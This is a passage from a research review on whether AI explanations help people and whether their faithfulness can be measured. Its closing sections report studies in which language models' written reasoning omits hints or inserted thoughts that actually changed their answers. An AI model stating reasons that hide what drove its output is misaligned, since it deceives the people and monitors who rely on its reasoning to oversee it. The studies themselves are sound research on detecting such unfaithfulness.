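The alien experiments deliberately removed prior knowledge, so they can't show how much it matters. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) offers some evidence. Eighteen computer science students used a tool that explains how a language model works internally, partly in ordinary sentences, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages. Students with more experience of language models tended to score higher, but the correlation (0.30) was not statistically significant. The paper takes this as a sign that the tool helped beginners keep up. With 18 people, though, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the result is also compatible with a moderate advantage for experienced students.

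Studies of explanations rarely include people who use screen readers. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations with users and found only one that included anyone with a visual impairment. They then built a screen-reader-compatible tool that predicts traffic and explains its predictions with LIME or Shapley values, each in a simplified and a detailed version. The text of the detailed LIME version gives a predicted flow of 5558.40 vehicles per hour and importance scores of 1778.71 for road occupancy and 1336.19 for speed.

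Ten people with sight loss signed up, and three took part fully. Two of the three were completely blind and one had low vision. All three said the simplified versions gave a better overall understanding, but they favoured detailed LIME when they needed depth. They found tables hard to picture even when the software read out the row headings. Peixoto and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and they asked for opinions without testing comprehension. The preference for simplified versions is still plausible, because a sighted reader can glance back at the line that defines "windy", while a listener has to remember the definition or navigate back to it. New concepts may therefore be even harder for listeners.

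### An experiment that could settle more

None of the newer studies varies an explanation's length and the familiarity of its concepts separately and then tests what people learned. A better experiment could use a real model, such as one that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia, and recruit nurses and patients. Some would read short explanations and others long ones, with medical terms, invented terms or no special terms. Some would listen instead of reading. A control group would see only the model's inputs and outputs.

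Participants would rate their understanding, predict the model's output for new patients, and then rate their understanding again. Some of the new patients should fall outside the range that the explanation covers, to identify participants who have learned the explanation but not its limits. Some participants should return after using the terms for several weeks, since a concept that slows readers on the first day may save them time later. Language models could write the long and short versions, if someone checked that both were true of the model.

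Such an experiment would need many participants. A study needs about 85 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between experience and test scores. Comparing versions takes many more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used about 250 people for each version in their first experiment, which varied only two things.

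## Do explanations improve what people predict and decide?

Few papers on explainable AI report an experiment that could answer this question. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a research database, and found 18,254 papers from the past decade on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 mentioned an evaluation by people in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, reported one.

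### How often researchers check

The true share is probably a good deal higher. The first search matched words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" near "AI" or "machine learning", so it also picked up papers that never claimed to help anyone understand a model. Some of these use explanations to make scientific discoveries. Suh and colleagues accept that such papers may not need a test with users, but think they are rare.

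The second search was too narrow. It required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and it did not include "user study" or "participants". One of the best-known experiments in the field had 1,626 participants, but its abstract mentions only "user studies". Going by the wording of the two searches, it would count among the 18,254 papers but not the 253.

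Reviewers who read papers one by one have mostly found higher rates. Suh and colleagues cite three such reviews, which found tests with users in none of 23 workshop papers, 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning, and about a fifth of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. A fifth is probably more accurate than 0.7%, at least for those conferences, but it still means most methods aren't tested with users.

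Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't say how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

Medicine has more user studies, but few of them test understanding. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. Of these, 33 measured understanding, but 17 of the 33 relied entirely on users' own reports of it. Only two used questionnaires to test what users believed about the model, and one other used open questions. Of all 82 studies, 31 measured trust and 23 measured how well people did the task. In one study, most of the experts could read the charts and identify the influential inputs but did not understand how the model behaved.

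### Predicting what a model will output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one of the more careful simulation tests, with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The test used two models. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

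In the first kind of test, the students predicted outputs for new inputs:

1. They studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the second kind, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this once without explanations and once with them.

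Hase and Bansal avoided a problem in some earlier studies, which had shown people an explanation of the output they were supposed to predict and so often gave the answer away. They also chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so that someone who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

Before seeing explanations, the students answered correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on income records. The table shows how many percentage points each method added. It groups the same answers in two ways, by type of data and by type of test. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

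| Explanation method | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors (rules) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes (a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Two of the 20 results are significant. About one would be significant by chance even if none of the methods worked, so the evidence for those two is weak. The students also saw everything twice, and the second look could have helped them without any explanations. But the margins of error are around 10 points, so a 5-point improvement from a method could easily have gone undetected.

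In one of the failures, the model had classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The Anchors explanation was a rule with one condition, the presence of the word "bittersweet". The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help students predict that the output would change to negative. To predict the effect of an edit, students need to know which words the output depends on, and a rule that gives only a sufficient condition doesn't identify them.

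The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the output. These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combination of all four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help.

Some researchers now use language models in place of the students, which is much cheaper. But if a model can work out the answer without the explanation, its success is no evidence that the explanation would help a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this problem in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". It also lists work that extends edited-input tests to longer generated answers, where explanations helped more on tasks that required skill than on tasks that required knowledge.

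### When the person and the model are equally good

Most people who use a model can see its output and have to decide whether to act on it. People who can predict a model's outputs may not make these decisions well. The usual source for this warning is *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). In its nutrition task, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so the best policy would have been to copy it.

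*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) listed eight other studies that researchers had cited in favour of explanations, and in all of them, too, the AI alone did better than people working with it. (This is Gagan Bansal, not Hase's co-author Mohit Bansal.) In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87%.

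When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI more often, even if they get no better at recognising its mistakes. Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right 87% of the time. If an explanation leads people to accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 10 = 7.4 points.

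Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants worked alone, with the AI's answer and confidence, or with the answer, confidence and an explanation. Each condition had about 100 people. For the reviews, bonuses started at 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn one by copying the AI.

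People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. Adding an explanation that highlighted the words behind the answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations made no significant difference on book reviews or logic questions either.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. As a result, people tended to be more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the average combines these opposite effects. The exception was book reviews, where people who saw an explanation of a wrong answer did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence in it. Most people could spot those mistakes themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants therefore learned to rely on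 the AI less.

To check whether the explanations were just poor, the researchers also wrote their own. For the book and beer reviews, one of them picked out a convincing phrase for each possible answer, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy. They also showed the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate, since doubting the AI's answer only helps people who can find a better one.

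### Results pooled across hundreds of experiments

A single experiment's result can be due to chance, so researchers have also pooled the results of many. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its self-updating successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find, read and code studies of generative AI.

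Both analyses use Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, g = 0.64 means that the average person with AI help does better than about 74% of people without it.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370, from 74 papers | 1,955, from 420 papers |
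| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |
| Experiments with explanations | No significant difference | Larger gain over the person alone |

People usually do better with AI help than without it, but on average they do worse than whichever is better alone, people or the AI. The 2024 analysis found that the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

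In one experiment from the 2024 analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. But they spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

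The two analyses seem to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, experiments with explanations showed neither larger gains over people working alone nor better results relative to the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They report the link only for gains over people working alone, and if the AI was usually right, explanations could produce such gains by persuading people to follow it. Studies with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks, participants or AI systems. A chatbot's reasons also often include facts about the task that the person lacked, which can help without revealing anything about the model.

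Neither analysis is a good substitute for an experiment like Bansal's, which randomly assigned people to see explanations or not. But the pooled results make it hard to believe that explanations, as researchers have usually designed them, reliably improve decisions by a large amount.

### A path anyone can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that these results are mixed because an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Many explanations don't do this, and for most tasks no explanation could make verification easy.

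A maze is one of the exceptions. Suppose an AI says that exit B is the way out and draws a path to it. Anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. If B is a dead end, every path drawn to it must cross a wall, so a wrong answer cannot come with a good explanation.

By contrast, the bank's list shows what each entry added to Ana's score: 40 for income, 0 for years in her job and −20 for debt. A loan officer can check the addition and compare the income with a payslip to catch a typing error. But suppose another applicant, Dan, has the same figures, and that Ana would repay the loan but Dan would not. The bank's model refuses both and produces the same list, so the officer cannot tell from the list that refusing Ana is a mistake.

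Written arguments fall in between. In principle, a reader can check an argument for an answer to a logic question. But an explanation is useful for checking only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong, and the researchers in Bansal's experiment wrote a plausible argument for every answer they had to explain, including the wrong ones. A reader who finds such an argument convincing has therefore learned little about whether the answer is right.

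Checking also takes effort, and people may decide that it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five maze studies with 731 people. Vasconcelos argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefits. Some researchers had instead blamed cognitive biases for earlier findings that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos found that overreliance varied with the difficulty of the maze and the explanation and with the money at stake, and that explanations reduced it in some conditions.

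A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a participant earns 20 cents for finding the right exit, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving the maze alone takes 40 seconds, and checking a drawn path takes 5. The participant values 5 seconds at 1 cent. The average payoffs are:

- **Accept the answer unchecked:** 0.8 × 20 = 16 cents.
- **Solve the maze alone:** 20 − 8 = 12 cents.
- **Check the path, and solve the maze only if the path is wrong:** 20 − 1 − 0.2 × 8 = 17.4 cents.

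Without a path, the participant earns the most by accepting every answer, even though a fifth of them are wrong. Checking earns more once the path is shown. If the explanation were instead a written list of turns that took 25 seconds to follow, checking would earn only 13.4 cents, less than accepting everything, so the participant would go back to doing that. The participant would also accept everything if the prize fell to 10 cents, because accepting would then earn 8 cents and checking the path 7.4. A researcher who ran only the 10-cent version might conclude that explanations do not reduce overreliance.

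On these assumptions, a participant who accepts a wrong answer may still have acted reasonably. Fok distinguishes between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by the strategy behind it. For someone who is right about fake reviews 55% of the time, following an AI that is right 73% of the time is a sensible strategy if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, even though each wrong answer they accept is a mistake when graded by outcome.

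### What an alien could learn from an explanation

People can sometimes catch a mistake without being able to verify the answer. The students who saw that the husky classifier relied on snow did not need to check each photograph, because they already knew that snow does not determine whether an animal is a dog or a wolf.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that explanations can improve decisions only when combined with knowledge of the task. They distinguish between what the model will output, what the right answer is and whether the model is wrong, and they prove two theorems about what a person can learn from an explanation computed from the model alone. The explanation can help a person predict the model's output when they can't see it. Once they can see it, they can learn nothing more from the explanation about the right answer or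 the model's errors unless they know something about the task.

This is because such an explanation is connected to the truth only through the model. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of letters with sport. But the alien can't judge whether the link makes sense, so it can do no better than accept every answer. The theorems also suggest why tests of prediction and tests of decision-making can give different results, since an explanation may be very useful for prediction but useless for decisions.

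Unlike the alien, a person can use knowledge of which inputs are relevant and how they should affect the answer. For example, someone who knows that race should play no part in predicting reoffending will distrust an output that relies on it. If a model predicts that someone will reoffend because they are well educated, a reader may suspect that it has the relationship backwards.

To test how much such knowledge matters, Chen and colleagues had 242 people judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a made-up model. Each of the eight profiles gave an age and a level of education. For 106 participants, the researchers relabelled these "feature A" and "feature B", so that they could make little use of what they already knew about age, education and income. This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels.

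The other important comparison involved 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They would expect a young, highly educated person to have a high income. When the model predicted this, changing its explanation to highlight age instead of education lowered their agreement from 91% to 84%.

Seven points is a modest effect, and the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy. People will agree when an explanation matches their beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. In the pneumonia data, a doctor who knew that asthma is dangerous was right to distrust the asthma rule, but a mistaken belief about another illness could lead a doctor to reject a sound prediction just as firmly.

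Explanations can teach people something new about the task. In one set of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake, which surprises most people. The hotels were in Chicago, and people who invent a review tend to name the city because they can't describe the street. Readers who work this out learn something about fake reviews, but others may well conclude that the model is broken.

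Chen and colleagues also suggest adding facts about the model's record to its explanations, such as how often it has been right when it relied on "Chicago", which would help even the alien. The confidence scores for reviews in Bansal's experiment also reflected the model's record, because the researchers had adjusted them using reviews whose correct labels they knew. This may be partly why explanations added so little to the scores.

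### Thirteen minutes with an unfamiliar model

Nearly all of these experiments were short. Bansal's participants spent about 13 minutes on a set of reviews, and half of Chen's finished in under three and a half minutes. A radiologist who uses the same tool every day for a year has time to learn where it goes wrong, and explanations might speed up that learning or make the radiologist careless. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled results do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

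Researchers recruited many participants online and paid them a few dollars at most. In the 2026 analysis, such workers gained less from AI than other participants did. They may have known less about the tasks, which on Chen's account would also limit how much an explanation could help them. But the medical studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe, which compared more and less experienced staff, had conflicting results. In one, the most experienced staff gained the most when explanations were added to the AI's output, while the least experienced did worse with explanations than with the AI's output alone.

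The AI systems have also changed a lot. In 2020, Bansal's team could find no program that wrote reasonable explanations for logic questions, so one of the researchers condensed explanations from a test-preparation book. Six years later, language models screened more than 15,000 records for the newest meta-analysis and extracted the results from the papers that qualified. People were as accurate as the AI in Bansal's experiment because the researchers chose questions that would make them so. On tasks where current models are far more accurate than the people using them, people have fewer mistakes to catch, and the remaining ones may be harder to see.

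Most of these experiments also put participants in the position of the loan officer, who must decide whether to trust the bank's model. An applicant like Ana instead wants to know what the model did with her data and whether she can challenge the result. Chen and colleagues point out that loan applicants may care more about the model and its errors than about the task, and their first theorem allows explanations to improve people's understanding of the model. An explanation that did not improve the officer's accuracy could still show Ana that the bank had the wrong income on file.

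## Can faithfulness be measured, and do the measures agree?

An explanation can help Ana challenge a refusal only if it is true of the bank's model, so somebody has to be able to check it. For a large network, nobody has a known correct explanation to compare it with. Researchers therefore change the input, change the model or ask an observer to predict the model's output, and see whether the results fit the explanation. Each test is reasonable, but their results often conflict.

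### Deleting what the explanation names

The most common test deletes the inputs that an explanation identifies as important and measures how much the output changes. In the earlier example of a YouTube comment marked as spam, deleting "channel!" lowered the probability of spam from 0.99 to 0.17, so an explanation that identifies this word does well. Researchers call the size of the drop, here 0.82, the explanation's comprehensiveness. A test of sufficiency keeps only the identified words and deletes the rest. Here a small drop is good, because it means those words are enough to produce the output.

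Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree completely. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive if it contains "superb" or "excellent", and one review contains both. An explanation that cites only "superb" has perfect sufficiency, because that word alone produces the output, but zero comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves "excellent" and the output doesn't change. The results are reversed for f(a, b) = a × b at (2, 3), if deleting an input means setting it to zero. Citing only a gives perfect comprehensiveness, because deleting a changes the output from 6 to 0, but the worst possible sufficiency, because keeping only a also changes the output to 0.

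Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey squares in it. If the output then changes sharply, the squares may be the cause rather than the missing information. A test called Remove and Retrain avoids this by deleting the supposedly important inputs from the training data as well and training a new model. But this tests a different model from the one the explanation described. It also requires retraining, which is often impossible, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

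### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the model instead of the input. If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. They did this in two ways:

- They replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down.
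- They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels.

Plain gradients, which show how fast the output changes with each pixel, changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions of the picture using one of the network's late layers. But Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

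With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, but the map's division of pixels into those for and against the output stopped resembling the original almost immediately. The method multiplies rates of change by pixel values, so the picture shows through even when the rates are random. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted them as explanations.

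A method that turned a network's parameters into coloured noise would pass this test, so passing proves little. Failing is more serious, but the result depends on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed. An ordinary photograph often has only one object to outline, which may be why maps from trained and random networks can look alike.

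A third kind of test measures whether an observer predicts the model's outputs on related inputs better after seeing the explanation. Hase and Bansal ran this kind of test with students. The score depends partly on the observer, so a perfectly faithful explanation could fail if it used mathematics the observer didn't know.

### Slopes and shares

For the function a × b at a = 2 and b = 3, LIME's local slopes were 3 for a and 2 for b. Shapley values divide the change in output from a baseline input among the variables. With a baseline of (0, 0), they were 3 for a and 3 for b.

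| Test | What the model does | Slopes: a 3, b 2 | Shapley values: a 3, b 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one input by 0.1 | Output rises by 0.3 for a and 0.2 for b | Correct | Wrongly shows a tie |
| Set one input to 0 | Output falls by 6 for either | Wrongly puts a first | Correctly shows a tie |

Each account is faithful by one standard and unfaithful by the other.

The size of the numbers can also mislead. The Shapley value of a is 3, but deleting a alone lowers the output by 6. The two Shapley values give the right total only when both inputs are deleted. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 6 and 6, which is right for deleting either input alone, but their sum of 12 is twice the actual drop from deleting both. No pair of numbers can be right about all three deletions, because the separate effects of deleting a and b don't sum to the effect of deleting both.

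### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one explanation but weighed against it according to another.

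The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. On a network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their 11 most important words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90). But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the picture, had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

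On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by inputs, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This looks like the disagreement over a × b. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so much of the disagreement is probably between correct answers to different questions.

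Practitioners don't seem to choose between methods by measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% choose arbitrarily or don't know how to choose, is based on these 14 people.

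*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. People would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what a person wants to know.

### What attributions cannot reveal

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing for a large family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods have two properties:

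- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

Two models, each with a single input, show the problem. Both return 0 when the input is 0 and 4 when it is 10. The first model's output rises steadily by 0.4 per unit of input. The second's rises to 8 when the input is 6, then falls by 1 per unit. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the input's attribution at 10 to be +4 for both models. But raising the input above 10 would increase the first model's output and reduce the second's.

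The proof generalises this. An attribution depends on what the model does near the baseline, which may be far from the case in question. Changing the model far from that case can therefore give the attribution any chosen value without affecting the model's behaviour nearby. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model is rising or falling. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any rising model, and q the lowest for any falling one. The theorem shows that p + q ≤ 1, and a coin toss already reaches that limit with p = q = 0.5.

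The theorem covers any class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, including moderately large neural networks but not linear models. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP usually fails on the models people train. To check that, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at identifying whether to raise or lower an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Slopes and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to chance.

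Slopes are reliable for small enough changes, as they were for a × b. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the input, as the bank could do with Ana's form.

Retraining creates a further problem when inputs are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce equally good models, some relying more on income and others on the ratio. They proved, in a proof checked by computer, that no ranking of such inputs can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They also found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

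They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This is useful to a scientist who wants to know which inputs tend to matter, but less useful to Ana, because the decision to refuse her came from only one model and the average could obscure how that model behaved.

### Three tests and three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), sets out what the competing criteria have in common. Each one contains three choices:

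1. **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to try, such as the same text without the named words.
2. **Assessment:** what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
3. **Aggregation:** how to combine the results, for example by averaging them.

They describe eight published criteria in these terms and prove that three of the best known can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Deleting the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance scores to the inputs:

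| Importance of inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Output with only the top two inputs (higher is better) | Output without the top two inputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

Infidelity is the average squared error from using the scores to predict the effect of a change, here deleting one input. The last two columns correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The explanations are all of the same model, but each does best on one criterion.

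Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, accuracy about the model, but that this requirement is incomplete. For example, a list of important inputs could mean that the output depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that the scores predict the effects of changes. Evaluators therefore have to decide what an explanation means in its setting, and they can use its form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves to do so.

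Their test case is the notice that US lenders must send to refused applicants, stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose these reasons, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold, since applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short of qualifying. One example in the official guidance similarly compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score.

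They find the use of Shapley values harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would not know from the notice to check it.

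Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two entries is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. Their approach rules out some choices and requires lenders to justify the rest, which is useful to an auditor. It covers only importance scores and selected inputs, tested by changing the input, so it doesn't settle how to test an explanation of a network's internal steps.

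### When a language model explains itself

A language model can explain its own answer, and a reader can test that explanation by using it to predict the model's other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Each question had two possible answers.

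1. The model answered a question about the first case and explained its answer.
2. Five language models acting as observers saw the answer without the explanation. They predicted what the model would say about the second case, which in most datasets differed in one or two features.
3. The observers predicted again after reading the explanation.
4. The researchers compared both predictions with the model's real answer.

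Explanations from every model helped, raising the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Since observers who are already accurate have less room to improve, the researchers also calculated

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It was much lower on moral dilemmas (6% on average) than on diabetes (43%).

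An explanation could help observers just by giving sensible reasons for the answer, whether or not they were the model's own. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain shrank by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so about nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on the explanation coming from the model itself. The difference was consistent across all five families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

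In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men.

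### Causes that the stated reasoning omits

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test this reasoning by adding a hint to the question and selecting the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. They know the hint mattered in those cases, so they can check whether the reasoning acknowledges it.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gave models several sample questions with a black square beside the correct answer, then a real question with the square beside an option that could be wrong. When models switched to the marked option, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, mentioned the square 3% of the time, while three reasoning models mentioned it 17%, 25% and 35% of the time. How often a model acknowledges a hint can also vary greatly with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with logic puzzles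 in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into the models' reasoning. One was that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted thoughts changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose them as the reason.

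The rates also depend on how acknowledgements are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic judges to the same reasoning in 10,276 cases, drawn from 12 models, in which a hint had changed the model's answer. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases, and adding a panel of language models raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7%.

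For hints that appealed to somebody's opinion, the panel method found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. A model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it, for example by writing that a professor suggested B and then arguing for B on other grounds. The choice of judge also changed how the models ranked, moving Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh. Young concludes that rates from studies with different judges can't be meaningfully compared. But even the judge that found acknowledgement most often found none in about one case in six.

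### How both findings can be true

Self-explanations can do well on tests of whether they help people predict a model's answers and badly on tests of whether they mention what drove a particular answer, because the two kinds of test use different cases. Suppose a model judges patients by their age and chest pain but also follows any note giving a professor's opinion, and always explains its answers by age and chest pain. If one record in fifty contains a note, the explanations will help observers predict most of the other 49 answers. A hint test uses only records where the note changed the answer, and the explanations omit the decisive cause in all of them.

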